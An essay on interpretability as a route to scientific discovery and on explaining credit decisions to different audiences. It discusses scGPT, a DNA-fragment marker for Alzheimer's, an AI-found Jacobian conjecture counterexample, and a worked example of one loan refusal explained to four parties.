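*Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (Kendiukhov, 2026) looked inside scGPT for a representation of how blood cells develop. Stem cells in the bone marrow turn into red blood cells and several kinds of immune cell through intermediate stages. Kendiukhov first had an AI system propose and test dozens of biological structures that scGPT might represent, while an AI reviewer rejected any that failed fixed criteria. One criterion required a result that chance would produce no more than once in 1,000 tries. With 50 hypotheses, the probability that at least one would pass this criterion by chance is about 5% (1 − 0.999⁵⁰), and the other criteria made a false success even less likely. The first hypothesis to meet every criterion was that scGPT represents the development of blood cells.

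Kendiukhov then extracted the relevant weights from scGPT and trained a small add-on that describes each cell by ten numbers. In this ten-dimensional space, cell types that are only a few steps apart in development lie close together. The extracted method put cells in developmental order better than established methods did, with an average rank correlation with the known order, ignoring direction, of 0.439, compared with 0.331 for Palantir, the best of the established methods. It also worked on two outside collections of cells, one with 564,253 cells, but the same approach failed in a test on a small collection from lungs.

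The weights were also partly readable. Kendiukhov split a compressed version into 64 components and removed them one at a time. Four components accounted for 66% of the total loss in accuracy, and they matched groups of genes associated with known families of blood cells. Keeping only these four reduced the accuracy of sorting cells into the main families from 82% to 57%.

This work gives biologists a new tool but hasn't yet taught them anything new about blood. Kendiukhov trained the add-on using an existing chart of blood-cell development, and the recovered structure agrees with the accepted account. The test of developmental order relied on the same kind of chart, which gave the extracted method an advantage over the methods it was compared with, since they hadn't used one. To make a discovery, researchers would need to find a difference between scGPT's structure and the chart, then show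 by laboratory experiment that scGPT's structure is correct. Kendiukhov suggests using the structure to choose candidates for such experiments.

It is also doubtful that scGPT has learned how genes control one another. Kendiukhov cites an analysis that found more than 107,000 interpretable features in scGPT and a similar model, many of them related to known biological processes. But only 6.2% of transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on and off, produced a response specific to the genes they control. The models seem to have learned mainly which genes are active together, and that is enough for many predictions.

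Researchers have taken a finding about Alzheimer's disease further by testing it without the original model. Cells release short pieces of DNA into the blood, and the company Prima Mente trained its model Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's from them. The interpretability startup Goodfire examined Pleiades and found that the length of the pieces was an important signal. Goodfire then trained a much simpler model on length alone. Given one person with Alzheimer's and one without, the simpler model would score the person with the disease higher about 78% of the time.

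According to Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page, a simple classifier based on this finding also worked in an independent group of people. The trade publication GEN explains that the pattern of fragments reflects how a cell died and how its DNA was packed, so a link with disease is biologically plausible. Anyone with suitable blood samples can test the idea without Pleiades.

The evidence comes from Goodfire, a company with a commercial interest in the result, which describes its test as a pilot study. A link between fragment length and Alzheimer's also doesn't show that the disease changes the fragments. The patients might have been older than the healthy people, or clinics might have stored their blood differently. Success in an independent group makes storage a less likely explanation, but an age difference could easily recur.

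### The model or the world?

Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, object that interpretability is "about interpreting the model, not the world". They accept that models can contain real knowledge. For example, researchers have found features in the protein model ESM-2 that match the places where proteins bind to other molecules. But biologists already knew about binding sites. The orbit model apparently contained no law to find, and a better interpretability method can't extract a mechanism that a model never learned.

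Posner and colleagues blame training, which rewards accurate predictions however the model arrives at them. A scientific explanation uses a few mechanisms to account for many different observations, and each mechanism consists of some entities and a rule for how they change. The researchers therefore propose building models out of reusable mechanisms from the start. The experiment by Liu and colleagues gives this some support, because a change in the model's design brought out the force.

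Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, make a similar point about brain science. They note that the ancient astronomer Ptolemy predicted the planets' movements accurately with a false theory, in which planets travel on circles that move along larger circles. Their modern example is Centaur, a language model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments better than traditional theories do. Critics found that it sometimes predicts choices accurately without any information about the task, by relying on patterns in a person's earlier choices. Someone who treated Centaur's workings as a theory of human decisions could end up describing those patterns rather than how people decide.

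In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) agree that scientists can't assume that a model matches the world. They treat a mechanism found in a model as a source of precise hypotheses, which scientists should test with experiments or new data, and without the model where possible. The work on fragment length roughly follows this plan.

Serre and Pavlick add that a hypothesis can be useful even if the brain turns out to work differently from the model. Researchers can make a language model answer "good" with "bad" by adding a direction for "opposite" to its activations, and the same direction works in other contexts. Human brains might represent relations between ideas in the same way. Neuroscientists could look for this in recordings of brain activity, and they would learn something about the brain from either result.

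This reply answers the objection but makes a weaker claim for interpretability. If an independent test decides whether a hypothesis is true, it doesn't matter whether the hypothesis came from a network or a guess. Reading a model is worth the effort only if it leads to hypotheses that survive testing more often than those from easier methods, or to ones that nobody would otherwise have thought of. Neither Goodfire nor Kendiukhov measured this.

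Philosophers of science disagree about how much a model's opacity matters. Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that what prevents scientists from understanding the world through a model is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is meant to represent, rather than opacity. Doctors have plenty of independent evidence that a mole's appearance is related to skin cancer, so an opaque model that recognises melanoma can add to their understanding. Much less evidence supports a model that supposedly detects sexual orientation from photographs of faces.

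On Sullivan's view, further research on DNA fragments would improve our understanding of Alzheimer's more than further study of Pleiades would. The orbit model is a harder case for this view. Scientists know exactly how its data relate to gravity, because Vafa and colleagues generated the data from Newton's laws, but the model's predictions still don't reveal those laws.

In 2023 Eamon Duede distinguished between treating a model's output as evidence and using it as a guide to something that scientists then establish by other means. Opacity is a problem when the output serves as evidence, but not necessarily when it serves as a guide. One of Duede's examples is a 2021 project in which mathematicians worked with DeepMind on knot theory. They trained a network to predict a knot's signature, one of its properties, from geometric measurements. Feature attribution showed that three of the measurements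 mattered most. The mathematicians guessed how these were related to the signature, found counterexamples, corrected the guess and proved a theorem. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so nobody has to understand the network to accept the theorem.

### A counterexample that anyone can check

A language model has since produced a famous result that people could verify before they understood it. The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that turn one list of numbers into another using polynomials, which are formulas built from addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant describes how the map stretches space around each point. If the determinant is never zero, two different inputs that are close enough together can't give the same output. The conjecture implied that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, no two different inputs can give the same output, however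 far apart they are.

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample found with Claude Fable 5, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* recounts. (The title is the text of the announcement.) If we write u for 1 + xy, the map turns (x, y, z) into these three numbers:

- u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

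Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0). A reader can check this by hand. For the second input, for example, the last formula gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed the result with the proof-checking program Isabelle, and other computer checks appeared on the day of the announcement.

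The calculation proves that the conjecture is false, but it doesn't explain how such an unlikely map can exist. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao points out that the determinant of a map like this would normally have many terms. For the determinant to be constant, about 1,300 of its coefficients must be zero, while each of the map's three formulas has at most 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao therefore thinks it very unlikely that anyone could find such a map by brute force.

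Mathematicians have since worked out a geometric explanation, which Tao presents in simpler terms. It starts from the multiplication of a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. Different pairs can have the same product:

t³ − 6t² + 11t − 6 = (t − 1)(t² − 5t + 6) = (t − 2)(t² − 4t + 3) = (t − 3)(t² − 3t + 2)

The product has three roots (1, 2 and 3), and any of them can belong to the linear factor, so three inputs can share an output. But changing the two factors very slightly moves the roots only slightly. As long as the linear factor's root was separate from the other two, it remains clear which one it is. Nearby pairs therefore have different products, as the conjecture requires.

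A linear and a quadratic polynomial together have five coefficients. Two equations, one of which keeps the roots separate, leave three free dimensions. A counterexample also requires a proof that the remaining pairs of polynomials form a space equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao proves this by calculation but says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

Tao's account explains why the map works, but not how Fable found it. The model may have done so by multiplying polynomials or in some quite different way. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, complain that the AI did not explain its answer. They show that some simple properties account for which combinations of x, y and z occur in the map, but they can't explain the coefficients. Asking Fable afterwards would produce a self-explanation, which might not be faithful to how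 it found the map.

| What people might want to know | What would tell them | The situation after Tao's post |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the conjecture is false | A calculation | Settled |
| Why the map works | A mathematical explanation | Mostly clear, with one step that still looks like a coincidence |
| How the model found the map | A record of its work, or a study of its internals | Not answered by the mathematics |

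### Which of these does science need?

The calculation is enough to establish a mathematical result, but mathematicians who want to build on it also need to know why it is true. Tao's explanation divides the problem into parts that they can change separately. For instance, they could try multiplying other kinds of polynomial, or ask whether a similar idea works in two dimensions, where the conjecture was still open when Tao wrote.

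Knowing how Fable found the map might help people solve similar problems themselves, or judge which problems a model could solve next, though it would add nothing to the proof.

In most sciences, no calculation can settle a question. To test the idea about DNA fragments, researchers need blood from many people, and the result can still mislead them if the patients differ from the healthy people in some other way. They can't test everything a model suggests, but an explanation of how it arrived at a suggestion can help them choose what to test. If Goodfire had found that Pleiades was responding to a trace of one clinic's equipment, researchers could have rejected the idea without collecting more blood.

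Scientists most need to understand a model when they can't check its predictions. An astronomer can compare a predicted orbit with the sky, but can't check a prediction of what would happen to a planet if its star lost half its mass. A model that had learned only to continue ellipses would probably predict that the planet would stay in orbit, and the astronomer couldn't tell from the model's near-perfect record on ordinary orbits that this was wrong.

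## Can one explanation serve all four purposes?

An economist who studies why people default on loans might also hope to learn something from the bank's model. Four people would then want the refusal explained: the applicant, the loan officer who supervises the decision, the engineer who maintains the model, and the economist.

In the invented case, the model gives "refuse" a probability of 0.80. That probability would be 0.30 without the late payments, 0.50 without the postcode, and 0.20 without either. For simplicity, suppose the bank now always takes the more likely answer and approves the loan if the two are tied. Suppose also that it replaces a withheld fact with one standard value, such as an average district for the postcode.

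### Four accounts of one refusal

The applicant needs a letter:

> We refused your loan because of two late payments in the past year and because of the district you live in. We would have approved it if you had made those payments on time, or if you lived in an average district. Your income made no difference. If our records are wrong, or if you had a good reason for paying late, you can write to us and a loan officer will review the decision.

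The officer needs a note before signing the refusal:

> The model recommends refusal because of two late payments (credit file, page 2) and the postcode, which our policy forbids it to use. The applicant mentions in their letter that they spent three months in hospital at the time of the late payments. The decision is yours to make from the file.

The engineer needs a report on the model:

> We ran 10,000 applications from poor districts twice. The model refused 4,000 with their real postcodes and 3,700 with an average one. In the application under review, replacing one activation in a middle layer removes 80% of the postcode's effect. This effect probably comes from the bank's old decisions, which we used for training. Our next step is to retrain the model without them and test it on new applications.

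The economist needs a finding about borrowers:

> Among borrowers with similar incomes and debts, 9% of those with two late payments defaulted, compared with 4% of those with none. The gap nearly disappears among borrowers who had lost a job, so job loss may cause both the late payments and the defaults. Two other banks' records show the same pattern.

The economist's finding isn't about the model. It doesn't cover our applicant either, because the bank never learns whether the people it refuses would have repaid.

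| | Applicant (justification) | Officer (control) | Engineer (improvement) | Economist (discovery) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | This refusal | This recommendation | The model's behaviour in thousands of cases, and its cause | Why borrowers default |
| Required accuracy | Names the main factors that really counted | Exposes any error in this case | Predicts what a repair will do | True of borrowers, whatever the model does |
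| Length | Half a page | A minute's reading | As long as necessary | A research paper |
| Access to the model | None for the reader, but the bank must be able to rerun it | Its output, with the case file | Ideally the weights and training data | Useful for ideas, but repayment records matter more |
| Timing | Soon enough to challenge the decision | Before the decision | Before release and after every update | Any time |
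| Test of success | The applicant can challenge a mistake or qualify later | The officer rejects bad advice and accepts good advice | The fault disappears from new tests | The finding holds in data the model never saw |

Researchers already have language models write the applicant's letter. In an example from *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 explains that a scoring model put an applicant's credit risk at 70%, above the 25% limit. Claude names the 48-month loan period as the strongest factor and recommends something closer to 18 months, the average among approved applicants. The applicant can't tell from this whether an 18-month loan would have been approved.

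In *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026), a small model, Qwen3-4B, both makes the decision and explains it. It is instructed to write a "short, friendly note" in an encouraging tone, with steps the applicant can take. The instructions don't require anything that would help an officer check the decision.

### Short reasons and complete ones

*Procedure without Judgment* (2026) defines a short reason exactly, as a minimal sufficient reason. A set of facts is sufficient if every application that shares them gets the same decision, and minimal if no smaller part of it is sufficient.

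One decision can have several such reasons. Suppose our application also listed a temporary contract, large debts and a recent move. Those three facts together would guarantee a refusal, and so would the late payments and postcode together. A letter that gave only the late payments and postcode would be true, but the applicant could pay on time for a year and still be refused again.

A simple procedure finds one minimal reason. It starts with all five facts and tries leaving each one out, keeping it out if the rest still guarantee a refusal. The reason it finds depends on the order in which it tries the facts. If it drops the postcode and then the late payments, it ends with the contract, the debts and the move. The bank could therefore send a short, sufficient reason that leaves out the postcode. An engineer needs all the reasons, but nobody can check every possible variation of an application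 written in free text.

Giving people more information can also backfire. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, a research note from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, had 8,860 adults judge five credit decisions made with a simple decision tree. Everyone saw the applicant's details and one of four explanations. One listed all the available data, while the others concentrated on the factors the algorithm had used:

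| Share of participants who | All available data | Factors used | Factors used, with sources and averages | The same, plus the exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged a refusal based on wrong data | 92% | 94% | 94% | 92% |
| Challenged a refusal based on one factor alone | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Challenged a refusal that ignored a relevant factor | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| Identified the most important factor | 67% | 85% | 83% | 85% |
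| Felt confident about challenging decisions | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

The explanations that taught people most about which factor mattered also made them worse at noticing bad logic. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who see a rule may check whether the algorithm followed it instead of asking whether it makes sense. The researchers counted the two refusals with bad logic as wrong because these conflicted with their own predictions, so participants had no way to verify the errors. The result is still awkward for the bank, because an applicant may need to spot both wrong data and bad logic, and an explanation that slightly helped people spot wrong data made them worse at spotting bad logic.

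### When the same method gives different answers

If the bank calculates one set of attribution scores and uses it for everyone, the scores may be right for only one of the users. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) describes a similar approach, in which a language model turns technical results such as SHAP values into explanations suited to different users. This solves the problem of wording but leaves the underlying scores unchanged.

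*Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) points out that the scores for a credit model depend on whether they explain the probability or the decision. In our case, the late payments contribute 0.40 to the probability of refusal and the postcode 0.20. But the model refuses only when both are present, so each gets half the score for the decision. The postcode's share rises from a third to a half for the same model and applicant.

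The applicant and the economist need different scores for another reason. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of calculating these scores. Suppose a bank's scoring model adds 10 points of risk for an applicant's late payments and ignores time out of work. In the bank's data, late payments and time out of work have a correlation of 0.8, and this applicant is equally far above average on both.

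Scores that are true to the model give the late payments 10 points and the time out of work 0. Scores that are true to the data also count what we can infer about one fact from another. If we knew only the time out of work, we would expect 0.8 × 10 = 8 points of risk. If we already knew about the late payments, the time out of work would add 0. Its score is the average of 8 and 0, which is 4, and the late payments get the remaining 6.

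An applicant who acted on those 4 points would waste the effort, because finding work wouldn't directly change the model's output. The economist would want to see them because they suggest that unemployment is related to default, though they don't show that it causes default.

Chen and colleagues found the same contrast in experiments. On real loan data, changing the factors that the first method ranked highest reduced predicted risk much faster. They then used gene measurements from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the second method found more of those 40.

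Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that another conflict is unavoidable for some models. No attribution method can always both give applicants the advice they want, which is advice that leads to approval, and give nearly identical applications nearly identical explanations, as an officer or auditor comparing similar cases wants.

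For example, suppose the bank approves loans of up to 24 months or at least 48 months, and applicants can change the length by up to 12 months. Someone asking for 30 months has to choose a shorter loan, and someone asking for 42 has to choose a longer one. If the advice changes gradually between 30 and 42 months, at some point it must be "change nothing", even though the applicant could get approved by changing the length. Fokkema and colleagues suggest giving several options, such as a shorter loan or a longer one. The conflict doesn't arise for linear models.

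### Reasons the bank would rather give

A letter that mentioned only the late payments would give a true and legally safe reason, but it would hide the postcode. So a bank can't use its letters to applicants as evidence that its model is sound.

Explanations need checking even when people agree with them. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) tested models that judge whether one sentence follows from another and cite the words behind their answers. When Qwen2.5-7B explained its answers to Bengali questions in English instead of Bengali, the words it cited matched people's choices better (0.507 compared with 0.375). For Hindi questions, the same switch to English lowered a measure of how much the answers depended on the cited words, from 0.719 to 0.461. Accuracy hardly changed.

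The bank also has reasons to keep parts of a true explanation secret. Suppose the engineer discovers that the model favours formal letters, as several models did in earlier tests. If the bank publishes this, applicants will write more formally without becoming more likely to repay. Publishing the effect of late payments is less risky, because people who respond by paying on time probably become better borrowers. So when the bank fears that applicants will game a criterion, the model often shouldn't be relying on it. But applicants can game reasonable criteria too. A healthy account balance, for example, may predict repayment until applicants learn to borrow money for a day before applying.

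Trade secrets can keep the explanation even from the bank. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, notes that suppliers may be reluctant to reveal how their models work or were trained. It cites a British survey in which half of the responding financial firms only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from other companies. Without details from the supplier, the bank's engineer may be unable to find the cause of a fault.

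Research on explanations often leaves out these conflicts of interest. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), for example, asked legal experts to assess explanations of a loan decision as if they were the bank's legal consultant. The study assumed that the bank gave the explanations voluntarily and truthfully, though it acknowledged that the bank's interests might differ from the customer's.

### One refusal and ten thousand

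The engineer's report shows that postcodes raise the refusal rate in poor districts by 3 percentage points, from 37% to 40%. This sounds minor to our applicant, who was refused because of the postcode. But of the 4,000 people refused in those districts, only 300, or 7.5%, were refused because of their postcode. The bank could truthfully tell the other 3,700 that a different postcode would not have changed the result.

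An officer who handled ten of these refusals would have a 46% chance (0.925¹⁰) of seeing none in which the postcode was decisive. Even perfectly faithful explanations of single decisions can therefore leave an officer unaware of the pattern. To find it, somebody has to collect and count the explanations, or test the model on many applications.

### Two cultures, or more?

Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify*, argue that research on explanation mixes two separate enterprises. They call these BLUE and RED, after the blue teams that defend a system and the red teams that attack it in computer security. BLUE research serves people such as bank customers and patients, and is concerned with trust, law and ethics. Its explanations should be simple. RED research helps experts question a model, find its bugs and learn from its data, so its explanations should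 be faithful and can be complicated.

Biecek and Samek think the field neglects RED research. They complain, for example, that reviewers expect tests on ordinary users even for tools that only developers will see. Their evidence is a selection of highly cited surveys from the previous year, most of which focused on trust and non-experts. These surveys show what their authors emphasised, but not how much RED research there was. By 2026, work on models' internals had become a large field, and its critics complained more about a lack of practical results than about a lack of research.

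The division explains why the applicant's letter and the engineer's report should be different documents. But it puts both the engineer and the economist on the RED side, although the engineer needs scores that are true to the model and the economist needs scores that are true to the data. Biecek and Samek accept that some cases won't fit, and say they chose two groups because a longer list would be harder to remember and apply. They also allow for "purple" methods, such as SHAP, that both sides can use.

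Pluralists hold that different questions call for different kinds of explanation, and that no kind is best for everything. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, distinguishes four:

- **Diagnostic:** what inside the model produced this output?
- **Expectation:** how does the model generally behave?
- **Explication:** can this particular person understand the output?
- **Role:** should a model be doing this job at all?

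Each kind of explanation has its own test. A letter explaining a decision can be easy to understand and still be wrong, so a good explication depends on a correct diagnosis. Even a complete account of the network wouldn't show that a bank should let a language model judge loans. Yao compares this with an air crash investigation, which starts with the flight recorder but also covers the crew, the maintenance and the regulations.

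IBM researchers built a toolkit on similar lines. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) matches each person involved in a loan with a method. The loan officer sees similar applicants from the past, the refused applicant learns which factors to change, and an executive gets a simple imitation of the whole model. *Creation of User Friendly Datasets* (2019) shows why the bank can't swap these methods. Learning that a similar applicant was also refused may help a scientist check the model, but it does little for the refused applicant.

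Pluralism can become an excuse, because anyone defending a useless explanation can say it was meant for another purpose. In *What do algorithms explain?*, Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024) object that researchers present explanation methods as a "panacea" without showing how they achieve any particular goal. Researchers typically argue that a method makes an unexplainable model explainable, so people will trust the model. But people may reject the explanation, or may already trust the model because of its record.

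Renftle and colleagues list seven questions that someone might ask about a spam filter, and conclude that existing methods answer only one, which is how the filter distinguishes spam from other email. The methods do this by representing the filter as a simple function of things people understand. They don't reveal what spam really is, just as an account of the bank's model doesn't reveal why people default. Renftle and colleagues also thought the methods ignored how developers had created a model, which is less true now that researchers can sometimes trace a fault to training data.

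A clear goal also helps when explanations conflict. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that many incompatible explanations of how a network works can pass the same strict tests. If two explanations of the postcode effect predict equally well which applicants the model will refuse, an auditor may not care which is right, but an engineer who has to choose which part of the network to change probably will.

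### Judging explanations by what people do with them

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common standard. It calls research on a model's workings actionable if it produces insights that guide actions towards some goal outside interpretability research. An action here is a decision that people would not have made without the insight.

They rate such work on concreteness, which is how precisely it specifies an action, and validation, which is how strong the evidence is that the action helps. "The model may be unfair to some districts" scores low on both. "Retrain the model without the bank's old decisions" is concrete but untested. It becomes validated if the bank retrains the model and new tests show that the gap is gone and the model is no worse at anything else.

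Orgad and colleagues also want researchers to name their audience:

| Audience | Example of an action | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Developers and researchers | Correct training data or remove a behaviour | Analysis of individual examples, and methods for changing the model |
| Engineers who deploy a model | Fix failures in one application | Explanations of errors |
| Experts in the subject | Check the model's reasoning | Explanations in terms of their own field |
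| End users | Accept or overrule an output | A brief rationale in ordinary terms |
| Policymakers and auditors | Enforce rules | Summaries of the whole system |

Orgad and colleagues argue that a method for changing models should beat simple alternatives such as prompting, and that an explanation for users should improve their decisions. Much research doesn't aim for this. At a 2025 workshop on the subject, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who described the work as not actionable enough. Orgad and colleagues accept Bau's case for curiosity-driven research, and don't expect every project to have an immediate application.

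Their standard suits the officer and the engineer well, because the bank can measure whether they make better decisions. It also fits part of the economist's work, and Orgad and colleagues count the chess concepts that grandmasters learned from AlphaZero as a success. It is less suitable for the applicant, who doesn't use the model and has no clear place in the table. An applicant may be entitled to true reasons even if the reasons are of no use to them. They might also act on a false reason, for example by spending a year looking for a better-paid job because the bank wrongly blamed their income. An explanation used for justification therefore has to be faithful as well as useful.

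### When one purpose helps another

Although the four people need different explanations, each can benefit from what the others learn. Once the engineer finds the postcode effect, the bank knows which 300 refusals to reopen. Our applicant's refusal is one of them, and the applicant now has much stronger grounds for a challenge than a single letter could provide.

Information can also pass back to the engineer. Several complaints from one district would give the engineer a reason to test postcodes. If officers often overrule refusals of people who have been in hospital, the engineer can check whether the model misreads letters about illness. Orgad and colleagues give a similar example from medicine, in which engineers discover a fault because a doctor complains about unreliable explanations.

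The economist's finding could help everyone else. If late payments predict default mainly among people who have lost a job, an officer has a reason to treat a patient differently if that patient has since returned to work. The applicant can use the same finding in an appeal, and the bank can change the model's instructions.

But the bank may not want to share what it learns, because the engineer's report could expose it to 300 claims. Biecek and Samek expect companies to keep secret their best tools for examining models. Repairing the model can also destroy evidence, because reviewing the old refusals requires rerunning the version that made them. The bank should therefore keep that version until the people it refused have had time to challenge the decision.
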